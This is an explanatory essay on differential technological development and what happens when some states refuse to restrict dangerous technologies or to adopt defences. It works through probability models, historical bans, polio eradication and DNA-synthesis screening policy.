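# Differential technological development without international agreement

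## What is differential technological development, and which parts of it need other states?

Differential technological development (DTD) is a strategy for managing the risks of new technology by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. A government, funder or company that follows it tries to delay technologies that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it, so that protection arrives first. Its advocates apply it mostly to fields where one accident or misuse could harm many countries, such as synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. No world authority sets the order of research in these fields, and the work goes on in many countries with competing governments. Advocates disagree about how much of the strategy can succeed without those governments' consent.

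The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity could destroy itself or lose its potential. He defined it as an effort to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, above all those that make other technologies less hazardous.

The argument for differential technological development starts from the weakness of bans. Someone will probably develop a technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many autonomous powers and limited surveillance, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories. The harm from a breach depends on the technology. A rule against ozone-destroying chemicals still prevents most of the damage if a few producers evade it, since the damage grows with the quantity released. Bostrom contrasted this with a microscopic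 robot that copies itself in the wild, where "even a single breach could be terminal". Policy should therefore aim at what it can affect, which is the pace of different technologies and perhaps their order. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, while delaying biological warfare agents for as long as possible.

### Why order matters if everything arrives anyway

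A strong form of this pessimism about bans is the technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, presents as plausible rather than proven. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, a government that cuts funding for a line of research only delays it, because instruments and general understanding keep improving elsewhere until the research takes very little effort to complete. The conjecture would be false if some capability were physically possible but too hard to reach however long people tried, or if people could develop it but never did. It leaves open whether anyone will use a capability once it exists.

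The historical record gives the conjecture some support. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg reviewed a long list of attempts to stop or control technologies, none of which fully succeeded. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s because code crosses borders easily. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has fared better, as have bans on human reproductive cloning, which hardly anyone wants. Bans tend to hold where the technology needs large, visible infrastructure, demand is weak, and a single authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail where the technology is cheap and easy to hide, incentives are strong, and many parties have a say. Almost by definition, no single authority governs relations between states, so an international ban on something profitable or militarily useful starts at a disadvantage.

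Timing still matters. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom restated DTD as a principle and argued that it holds even if every technology that can exist will exist. Ideally the protective technology comes before the destructive one. If it comes after, a short gap is better than a long one, because other countermeasures, or luck, may prevent disaster in the meantime. Sandberg gives the historical example of vaccines, which could have come before long-range sea voyages and would then have prevented massive epidemics in the New World.

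### Three kinds of protection

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) divided the technologies worth speeding up into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), kept the division and renamed the strategy. The three types of technology differ in whose cooperation they need, which matters a good deal when the parties are states.

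A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. One example is the permissive action link, a coded lock on nuclear weapons that the United States introduced in the 1960s. Such a device protects only if the owner of the dangerous technology installs it and uses it properly. Sandberg notes that resentment within the American military delayed the locks for years, and that the codes may have been set to all zeros. A government has even less power to make a rival state install such a device than to make its own military do so.

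Defensive technologies reduce the harm a dangerous technology can do without changing the technology itself, as seat belts do for cars. They require cooperation from the people at risk. For example, a country can vaccinate its population against a pathogen without asking anything of the laboratory that might release it.

Substitutes deliver the same benefit at less risk, and replacements for ozone-depleting substances are the standard example. A good substitute can spread between countries without a treaty once it is cheap enough, and persistent early investment can make it cheap. The price of solar modules, for example, has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total volume shipped. Substitution does little, however, to stop someone who wants to cause harm, such as a terrorist looking for a pathogen, who has no use for a safer one.

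### The puzzle in the delaying half

Differential technological development (DTD) means slowing dangerous technology and speeding up protective technology. The two parts require very different things from other states.

Restraint fails if even one state goes ahead, a problem that Sandberg, drawing on earlier work, calls the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that twenty states could each develop a technology that is harmful on balance, and that each has an independent one-in-ten chance of misjudging it and going ahead. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Acceleration, by contrast, can succeed with one willing funder. If the technology is instead a useful vaccine, and each state has an independent one-in-ten chance of seeing its value and paying for it, the chance that at least one pays is also about 88 per cent. Supporters of what they call defensive acceleration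 build their case largely on this half of differential technological development.

The delaying half has no such advantage. Bostrom proposed DTD because no ban can be watertight, but delay requires restraint from the same autonomous powers, with the same limited surveillance, and so has the same problem. He largely concedes this in the 2002 paper. In his scenario, a laboratory has just built an advanced nanotechnology that others will soon copy, and dangerous devices are much easier to make than defences. His remedy is temporary regulation covering every nation, with pressure on states that refuse to join and force if persuasion fails.

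One answer is that delay is a more modest goal than prohibition, because it has to hold only until the defence is ready rather than for ever. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, goes further and calls Bostrom's treatment of bans "overly dismissive". An imperfect ban can still be useful, just as it is sensible to fit locks to a house even though they will not stop a determined burglar. Nielsen adds that a technology's commercial potential can change. Public opposition seems to have made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to develop that nobody has pursued them, even without an outright ban, though Nielsen offers this only as a plausible example.

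The comparison between restrictions and locks is persuasive when harm accumulates, because fewer burglaries then mean less loss. It is less persuasive when the first burglar can take everything. In that case, an imperfect restriction helps only by delaying the harm, and the value of the delay depends on how soon a defence will be ready.

### The window of vulnerability

Two dates make this precise. Let *A* be the year in which a dangerous technology first reaches someone who may cause harm with it, and *D* the year in which adequate defence is in place. The window of vulnerability is the time between them:

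W = D − A

If a technology will reach a dangerous user in year 10 and the defence against it will not be ready until year 14, the world is exposed for four years. If all states together delay the danger by three years and speed up the defence by two, the technology reaches the dangerous user in year 13 (*A*) and the defence is ready in year 12 (*D*), a year before the danger arrives.

| Policy | A | D | W |
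|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Delay the danger by three years | 13 | 14 | 1 |
| Speed up the defence by two years | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Both | 13 | 12 | −1 |

Neither half closes the window alone, but shortening it reduces the risk. If each exposed year carries a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, the risk is about 19 per cent over four years, about 10 per cent over two, and 5 per cent over one. A general advance that brings both dates forward equally does not change *W*. Bostrom accordingly treated developments that help offence and defence alike as neutral for security, except when they come from countries "we identify as responsible", where he considered them an advantage, though not every state will agree on which countries those are.

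The formula assumes that *D* exists, but for some dangers it may not. Bostrom (2019) gave nuclear weapons as a possible example. Without an adequate defence, the world stays vulnerable for as long as the dangerous technology survives. DTD cannot solve that problem by itself, so safety then depends on restraint, policing or some other change in how states behave.

*A* can also fall well after the moment of invention. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the interval in AI an "adaptation buffer". The first developer to reach a given capability spends an enormous amount, but the cost of matching it drops so fast that a task which once needed a world-class computing cluster may run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later. Toner would use the interval to build defences and would stretch it a little, for instance by keeping the newest models private for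 a time. She argues that trying to stop the spread indefinitely would be both ineffective and oppressive.

A single company can act on this logic without a treaty. In 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that similar capabilities would soon spread. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* gave early access to firms that run or protect critical software, including Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco, so that defenders would have a head start. That head start lasts only until another developer reaches the same capability and releases it on different terms.

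AI may also make both dates harder to steer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that as AI systems take over AI research, safety work may speed up less than capabilities work because safety progress is harder to measure. Human institutions may not speed up at all. *A* would then move forward faster than *D*.

### Three things called "agreement"

Protection of this kind is often a global public good, meaning that it benefits every state, including those that did not help pay for it. If one country deflects an approaching asteroid, countries that contributed nothing are just as safe, so each has some reason to let others pay. Bostrom classed the reduction of existential risk as a global public good and wanted an international framework to share the cost.

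A holdout is a state that has not accepted a restriction or adopted a defence that others have. It may doubt the danger, want the profits, distrust its rivals, lack the money or be bargaining. Bostrom warned that states could hold out for better terms until meeting all their demands became infeasible, even where every state would gain if all signed.

The damage a holdout does depends on what the other states have agreed to, and discussions of DTD use "agreement" to mean at least three different things.

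A treaty restricting the dangerous technology is the most demanding option, because each party must give up or postpone something it may badly want and trust the others to do the same. The treaty is meant to delay *A*, but because *A* is the date of first access, it may not move even if most states comply.

Common adoption of a defence means that states take up, for example, a vaccine, a software repair, or a rule that companies selling synthetic DNA must screen their orders. No state has to give up a weapon or a market, and lack of money or administrative capacity may be as much of an obstacle as unwillingness. A state that does not adopt the defence mainly exposes its own people, although for some dangers it also leaves everyone else less protected. In that case there is no single *D*, and the world as a whole is not protected until every country whose gap would endanger others has adopted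 the defence.

A state can build defensive technology without other states' consent, but whether the technology makes it safer can depend on how rivals respond. If a state builds a missile shield, its rival may conclude that the shield is meant to protect the state from retaliation after a first strike, an objection that many analysts raised against Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme. The rival cannot block the shield, but it can build more missiles, and the state may then face a larger threat than the one it set out to stop. What counts as defensive is also open to dispute well beyond missile defence.

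## What happens when some states refuse to restrict a dangerous technology?

A government can ban a dangerous technology at home, but the danger may come from abroad. Bostrom raised this problem in the 2002 paper that introduced DTD. He imagined most countries passing and enforcing laws against some destructive form of nanotechnology, and asked whether anyone would really be safer if "some less scrupulous countries decide to forge ahead regardless". The states that held back would have given up the technology and would still face the risk. In his view, many existential risks are like this, and measures within one country, or even most countries, cannot reduce them much.

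### The fastest developer sets the date

*A*, the year in which the technology first reaches a dangerous user, is the earliest date among all the states that might develop it:

A = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

Each *a* is the year in which one state's work would put the technology within such a user's reach. In the earlier example, the leading states would do this in year 10 without restraint, and universal restraint delayed it to year 13, a year after the defence was ready. If one state refuses to slow down and does it in year 11, then *A* is 11, *D* is 12 and *W* is 1, so the world is exposed for a year.

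The holdout has cut the delay from three years to one, because everyone else's restraint cannot delay the technology by longer than the holdout lags behind the leaders. If the holdout would have arrived in year 10, everyone else's restraint causes no delay, and if it would not arrive until year 13 or later, its refusal does no damage. Which states refuse therefore matters more than how many do, since one state with the best laboratories could eliminate the delay by staying outside a treaty, even though a hundred states without the necessary laboratories could do so without changing *A*.

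A delay of a single year still has some value. With the faster defence but no restraint by any state, the window would be two years, so the other states' restraint roughly halves the risk.

This gain depends on the defence staying on schedule. Some defences are easier to build for people who work with the dangerous technology, so states that stop this work may also fall behind on protection. If *D* slips from year 12 to year 13, the window is two years again, and restraint has only given the lead to a state that refused to restrict the technology.

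### What partial restraint is worth

Governments do not know these dates in advance, and any of several holdouts might be first, so it helps to work with probabilities as well. Suppose ten states each have a 10 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous technology over some period, whether by accident or on purpose. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If nine of them adopt restrictions that cut their own chance to 1 per cent, the combined chance falls to 1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.9), or about 18 per cent. If the tenth state joins them, it falls to about 10 per cent.

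| States that restrict | Chance of at least one release | Expected number of releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 1.00 |
| Five | 44% | 0.55 |
| Nine | 18% | 0.19 |
| All ten | 10% | 0.10 |

When harm accumulates, as with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the expected number of releases is the better measure of risk. Restraint by nine of the ten states can remove 81 per cent of the expected damage, and the rest is tolerable. When a single release would end in catastrophe, as with Bostrom's self-copying robots, the better measure is the chance of at least one release. Restraint by nine states greatly reduces that chance too, but only to 18 per cent. The risk also recurs, and if the odds stay the same, the chance of catastrophe over five periods is about 62 per cent.

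The last state to join also matters more in the terminal case. The first of the ten to restrict lowers the total by about 3.5 percentage points and the tenth by about 8. Until the tenth state restricts, the total cannot fall below that state's own 10 per cent, however careful the other nine become.

These figures assume that the states' chances are independent, so they may be too high or too low. If every state relies on the same faulty safety equipment, releases will tend to happen together, and the chance of at least one is below 65 per cent even before any state shows restraint. The more worrying possibility is that restraint in nine countries raises the risk in the tenth, because scientists and investors move there or its government sees an opportunity to lead. If the tenth state's chance rose to 30 per cent, the total would be 36 per cent instead of 18. The tenth state's chance would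 have to rise to about 62 per cent to cancel the benefit of the other nine's restraint.

### When a well-meaning state goes ahead

A state with good intentions may still use a dangerous technology that others have decided against. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies groups whose members all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their judgement of what that is. In one example, any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it. The most optimistic nation estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, in effect deciding for all twenty, and the average global temperature falls by almost a degree.

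In their model, a step has a true value *V* for the common good. Each state sees that value with some random error and acts if its own estimate is positive. When *V* is negative, the chance that at least one of *N* states acts by mistake is

P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ

where *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*. Suppose that *V* is −1 and that the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A single state would then go wrong about 16 per cent of the time. With four states the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent. None of these states is selfish or biased. The group errs so often only because each extra state is another chance for someone to be too optimistic.

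Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. States can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although this takes time, may not end the disagreement, and can be dangerous if the information is itself hazardous. A state can also discount its own judgement by asking how good the step is likely to be, given that every other state has considered it and declined. On their assumptions, if four states are able to act, each should do so only if it estimates the step's value at more than 1, whereas a lone state could act on any estimate above zero. Finally, states can defer to the group by following existing law, holding a majority vote, or acting as they expect the majority would vote.

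The same assumptions about error show how these rules compare for four states:

| Rule | Harmful step (value −1) goes ahead | Beneficial step (value +1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on any positive estimate | 50% | over 99% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1 | 9% | 94% |
| Three of the four must approve | 1% | 88% |
| All four must approve | under 1% | 50% |

Requiring unanimity prevents almost all harmful steps, but it also blocks half of the beneficial ones, because one mistaken pessimist can veto them. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and cite treaties that every signatory must ratify as an example. Honest error can therefore undermine an agreement to restrict a dangerous technology in two ways. One state may underrate the agreement and block it, and another may overrate the technology and develop it.

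Deference is also harder between governments than within a country. A national law can stop a reckless laboratory, but if each country follows only its own law, the unilateralist's curse applies to states, and the country with the most favourable view of the technology is the most likely to permit it. A vote among states has a similar weakness. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations, one of which wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. The other four could reasonably exclude it from the vote, but that would not stop it. Deference has worked among scientists, in a case where they did not have to worry about an enemy army doing the work first. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975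 produced guidelines.

Critics doubt that the curse is a serious problem. The essay *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that it affects only people who ignore their own fallibility. The second row of the table supports this, since a higher threshold removes most of the harmful steps with little loss. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* relies on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now recognise as progress came from mavericks acting against the views of their time. Bostrom and colleagues reply that scholars of the past may have been far too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right level of independence. For a technology that could end civilisation, the historical record is weak evidence, because nobody would have been left to record a failure.

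Better judgement does not help, however, when a state understands the danger and goes ahead for profit or military advantage.

### Which restrictions have held

The historical cases show that a state's motives for refusing to restrict a technology matter a great deal. They also support Sandberg's conditions for a successful ban: visible facilities, weak demand and a single authority in charge.

Encryption in the 1990s met none of these conditions. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption software, partly to keep it from criminals and hostile governments, but programmers elsewhere could write their own. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey found in December 1997. At least 167 used strong algorithms, and on average the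 foreign products were about as good as American ones. Some foreign firms advertised the American controls as a reason to buy from them. The German company Brokat entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and soon had half the European market.

Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry group, helped fund that survey. Its count of products also does not show how many people used them or how many would have existed without the controls. The U.S. Department of Commerce argued that controls could still be very effective, because a core group of leading firms supplied much of the world's cryptography and the new producers were mostly in friendly countries. This argument is reasonable for ordinary customers, who tend to use whatever their software already contains. It is weaker for a government or criminal group seeking strong encryption,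 which needs to find only one supplier.

Blinding laser weapons are a more encouraging case, because states agreed to ban them just as they were about to spread. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recounts that in spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was marketing a portable laser for use against enemy soldiers' eyes. The American army was about to buy a rifle-mounted system that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. At a preparatory meeting that January, the United States had been the only delegation to oppose a ban outright. It changed its policy in September after pressure from members of Congress and Human Rights Watch. China agreed to negotiate, and the conference adopted the ban in October. The United States cancelled its laser rifle the same month.

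Weak demand seems to have made this possible. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, quotes a senior Pentagon official who said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding people. Both countries could give up the weapon without losing much. The agreement is also undemanding because it prohibits use and transfer but, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, allows states to develop and stockpile the weapons. The legal database vLex lists 109 parties, which leaves many states outside. Austria argued for the ban on transfers because a party that gave up using the weapon might otherwise sell it to a state that had not. Such a ban can slow a holdout only if it cannot build the technology itself.

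### Research that moves abroad

Restrictions on research should be easier to enforce than restrictions on finished technology. Sandberg observes that researchers usually work openly, in organisations that want to obey the law and need funding and prestige. But many researchers can move or find partners abroad, as American policy on embryonic stem cells shows. These cells come from early human embryos and can develop into any tissue. In August 2001 President George W. Bush barred federal money for research on new embryonic stem cell lines, although private and state-funded work remained legal.

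*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) measured how US funding restrictions affected stem cell research. It compared citations to the field's founding papers with citations to papers on RNA interference, a genetic technique that emerged at about the same time and that the restrictions did not affect. American stem cell research fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level, but most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Scientists at elite universities then found other money, and others worked with colleagues in countries with looser rules.

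Over the decade, the federal limits on funding for human embryonic stem cell research made little difference to total American output. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found that 34 per cent of the world's papers in the field had American authors, about the same share as in comparable fields. State governments replaced some of the lost funding, providing $250 million in 2007 alone. Nearly 30 per cent of the American papers had foreign co-authors, mostly from permissive countries. Interviewees in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given them an opportunity in the field.

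Stricter policies had more effect within the countries that adopted them. The ten countries that Vakili and colleagues classed as constrained, including Germany and Japan, produced 11 per cent of the embryonic stem cell papers but 25 to 28 per cent of those in comparison fields. Countries with flexible rules produced a larger share of the stem cell papers than of those in the comparison fields. These shares show that a country can largely keep out of a field while others carry on, but not whether the world as a whole did less of this research than it otherwise would have. If a country kept out of a dangerous technology in this way, the other countries' progress would set *A*.

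Something similar may be starting with the editing of human embryos. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that 70 countries have laws against making changes that children would inherit. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls from embryos he said he had edited, and he later went to prison. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes two American companies, Origin Genomics and Preventive, that are working towards gene-edited babies, although creating one is still illegal in the United States. Preventive has raised about $30 million, according to Business Standard (2025), and the journalist Katherine Long told KQED that it was looking at other places to do the research, possibly the United Arab Emirates. One edited baby does not endanger the rest of the world, so the existing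 laws can still prevent much of the harm even if a few clinics evade them. The same rate of evasion would be far more serious for research on a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

Nielsen compares bans to door locks to argue that a ban can still be worth having when some states ignore it. The ten-state example supports him, since the total risk fell steeply even with a holdout. How long a restriction stops a determined holdout depends on what the holdout lacks. A country that wanted encryption needed only competent programmers, but one that wants to make advanced computer chips needs photolithography machines, which print the circuits. Nielsen notes that the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced of these machines. In 2018, the United States began pressing ASML to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's advantage was surprisingly hard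 to copy, and he thinks copying it might take well over a decade.

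## What happens when some states do not adopt the defences?

In 1796 Edward Jenner showed that infection with cowpox, a mild disease, protected people against smallpox. The last natural case of smallpox was in 1977. For most of the 181 years in between, much of the world's population did not have this defence. One successful inventor can create a defence, but putting it in place everywhere takes money, trained staff and consent in every country.

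The delay can reopen the window of vulnerability. In the earlier example, full restraint and faster research made the defence ready in year 12, a year before the danger arrived in year 13. Suppose that four of five states put it in place at once and the fifth does so only in year 20. The fifth state is then exposed for seven years. If a gap in one country endangers all the others, the whole world is exposed for those seven years, because

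D = max(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

where each *d* is the year in which one state has the defence in place. The fastest developer sets *A*, and for this kind of defence the slowest adopter sets *D*.

### Three ways in which contributions combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good is the sum of all contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, supply equals the smallest contribution, as when each landowner on a low island builds one stretch of the sea wall and the flood comes in at the lowest point. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest. Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), applied this kind of distinction to global public goods. Cutting greenhouse gases depends on the total effort, one capable country could deflect an asteroid for everybody, and eradicating a disease requires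 every country to eliminate it.

Suppose that five states protect themselves at levels 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2. The world's protection is 38, 9 or 2, depending on the rule, and so is the best use of another three units of effort:

| Levels of protection | Sum | Best-shot | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 2 | 38 | 9 | 2 |
| One leading state rises to 12 | 41 | 12 | 2 |
| The last state rises to 5 | 41 | 9 | 5 |

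Inventing a vaccine is close to a best-shot good, since a vaccine that works in one country will usually work in others. The same is true of writing a software patch or finding a better method of making AI systems safe. But people still have to use these defences. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, because many owners had not installed the patch. Installing a patch mainly protects the owner, but each installation also adds to other people's protection by leaving criminals with fewer machines from which to attack them.

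Disease surveillance is closer to a weakest-link good. An outbreak can begin anywhere, and the first warning usually comes only when the country where it began detects it. The fit is not exact, because foreign laboratories can test samples for a country that has no laboratories of its own, or detect the disease in travellers. Vaccination is harder to classify because it benefits the vaccinated person regardless of what others do, but eradicating a disease requires enough immunity everywhere.

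### How much immunity is enough

Let *R* be the number of people whom one infected person infects, on average, when nobody is immune. If a share *v* of the population is immune, that number falls to *R*(1 − *v*). The disease dies out when each case causes fewer than one new case, which requires

v > 1 − 1/R

With *R* = 4, more than 75 per cent of people must be immune for an outbreak to shrink. In a country where only 40 per cent are immune, each case still infects 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 others, so one case leads to about 80 new ones in the fifth round of infection.

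If that country has four neighbours of equal size, each with 84 per cent immunity, the average across the five is just over 75 per cent. The disease still persists in the least protected country, because most people catch it from others nearby, and travellers carry it abroad. In the well-protected countries each case infects only 0.64 others, so an imported case leads to fewer than three cases in total, on average, before the outbreak ends. These countries still cannot stop vaccinating, and raising their own immunity from 84 to 95 per cent would do nothing to end the disease in the country that keeps exporting it.

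The calculation treats a national population as evenly mixed, but no population is. A country can exceed the threshold on average and still have districts where the disease circulates, and polio now survives in such districts.

### Smallpox and polio

In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox, and the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal the following year. Progress was slow until the WHO began an intensified campaign in 1967, when the disease still infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The campaign cost about $300 million. Countries where smallpox was circulating paid roughly two-thirds, and foreign donors paid the rest. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States supplied money and experts.

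Donors had a selfish reason to help. The United States was spending about $150 million a year on vaccination and other precautions against smallpox, which it no longer had, and it could not safely drop all of them until every other country was free of the disease. It therefore depended on Ethiopia and Somalia, two of the last countries to eliminate smallpox, and extra vaccination at home could not substitute for elimination there.

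Smallpox was also a favourable target. It had no animal host. Its rash was easy to recognise, so health workers could find each case and vaccinate the people around the patient. This method stopped outbreaks even where overall immunity was below the herd immunity threshold. The freeze-dried vaccine survived heat, and workers needed little training to give it.

Polio is harder to find because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Records 4 New Polio Cases as 2026 Total Rises to 19* (2026) reports that by mid-August, Afghan health workers had investigated 4,325 cases of sudden paralysis to find the 19 caused by polio. Pakistan had only three confirmed cases by then, but 118 of its sewage samples contained the virus.

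When the international campaign against polio began in 1988, the disease was paralysing an estimated 350,000 people a year in more than 125 countries. Governments, Rotary International and the Gates Foundation have since paid most of the campaign's cost, which exceeds $20 billion. Wild poliovirus is now endemic only in Pakistan and Afghanistan. Pakistan had confirmed 12 cases in 2026 by 4 December, down from 31 in 2025, according to Arab News' *Pakistan confirms 12th polio case of 2026 ahead of nationwide vaccination drive* (2026). Afghanistan's count rose from 21 in all of 2025 to 42 by 23 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026), and reached 50 by early November.

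Afghan officials attribute the increase to refugees returning from Pakistan. Pakistani officials have linked three cases in one border district to strains circulating in Afghanistan, according to The Tribune's *Pakistan reports ninth polio case from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026). Both accounts may be right. The virus can cross the border in either direction, so neither country can eliminate polio for long while the other has it.

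Pakistan's government wants to eradicate polio and plans to vaccinate more than 45 million children in December 2026, but its vaccinators cannot safely reach some places, such as parts of Bannu district in the north-west. Militants and some hard-line clerics have spread a false claim that the vaccine causes infertility. IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) describes attacks in September and November that killed four police officers assigned to protect vaccination teams. A treaty would add little here because the government already supports vaccination, and the people who refuse it would not be signatories.

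Some of the distrust originated abroad. In 2011 the CIA used a hepatitis vaccination drive in Pakistan as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden. The next year a militant commander banned polio teams from North Waziristan, partly on the grounds that vaccinators might be spies.

When one region refuses a defence, countries far away can be harmed. Several states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination in 2003 because of a rumour that the vaccine caused infertility, and the virus spread from there to about twenty countries that had been free of it, including Indonesia.

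### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which make it from a digital sequence. Vaccine researchers depend on this service, but someone could also use it to make a dangerous pathogen. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check the customer, before deciding whether to fill it.

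*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) compares policies around the world. None of the jurisdictions it covers yet has a rule in force that requires every supplier to screen.

| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Binding rule for buyers with federal life sciences funding, in full force from October 2027 |
| European Union | Mandatory screening proposed in December 2025, not yet law |
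| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since 2024 |
| New Zealand | Mandatory screening in a stalled bill |
| China and India | No national screening policy |

The White House issued the American rule on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists with federal funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order above a minimum length. An institution that breaks the rule can lose its funding. The rule does not cover private buyers, and *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding. Congress is considering bills that would cover the whole market.

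Elsewhere, governments are still deliberating. OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026) reports that members of Austria's upper house were discussing the European law as a proposal in October, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that British ministers are considering legislation. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that France already lists synthetic DNA among its controlled biological materials but has not told suppliers how to screen for it.

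A country's laws do not reliably show whether its suppliers screen orders. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, and no national policy on screening, yet large Chinese companies such as BGI belong to an industry consortium whose members agree to screen. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify, though others may screen without publicising it.

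How much partial coverage helps depends on the buyer. Suppose that 90 per cent of suppliers screen perfectly. A careless researcher who orders from whichever company is convenient will be screened about nine times in ten, and each further supplier that screens improves those odds. A determined buyer who expects a refusal will look for one of the other 10 per cent. Against that buyer, screening is a weakest-link good, so raising coverage from 90 to 99 per cent achieves little if the buyer can still find and use a supplier in the last 1 per cent.

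A supplier that does not screen orders may be abroad, and an order from it may have to pass export controls, customs and the buyer's own institution. Zakaria and colleagues therefore regard screening as one of several imperfect layers of defence. They also warn that a buyer can choose a country where several of these layers are weak.

Rules in a large market can affect suppliers elsewhere. American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign companies that want to sell to them would have to meet American rules. Mehta and Hopkins think that national requirements could therefore reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. This is a good reason for the United States to act first, but covering half of the orders would probably remove less than half of the danger, because a buyer with bad intentions would try to order from a supplier that the rules don't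 cover.

### Why states fall behind

Most governments have never considered DNA screening, and few have decided against it. Zakaria and colleagues attribute much of the gap in screening to missing policy, cost and unclear rules. They cite interviews in 15 African countries, where researchers said that their suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few governments had clear regulations on DNA synthesis. Strict standards can make matters worse, because a small company that must begin with the most advanced methods may not screen at all. Zakaria and colleagues therefore recommend starting with basic checks and cheap or subsidised tools. Sandberg similarly argues that protective technologies in general work best when they are simple and spread easily to wherever people need them.

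Distrust between governments can keep a state from adopting a defence even when it is free. A country may suspect that a foreign screening tool lets its owner see local research. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, based in Geneva, provides such a tool. It developed the tool with experts from four continents and hosts it in Switzerland so that the tool does not appear to belong to any one power.

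Screening also invites free riding. The supplier pays for the checks and loses some sales, while the benefit goes to everyone who might otherwise have caught the disease. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive at a DNA company that screens, complains that competitors who skip the checks may win the order. This helps explain why leaders of American DNA manufacturers made the unusual request to be regulated. In June 2026, they joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening, which FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes. A national law removes the disadvantage among companies selling in the same market, but a similar one remains between countries, since a country that doesn't require screening may attract business from those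 that do.

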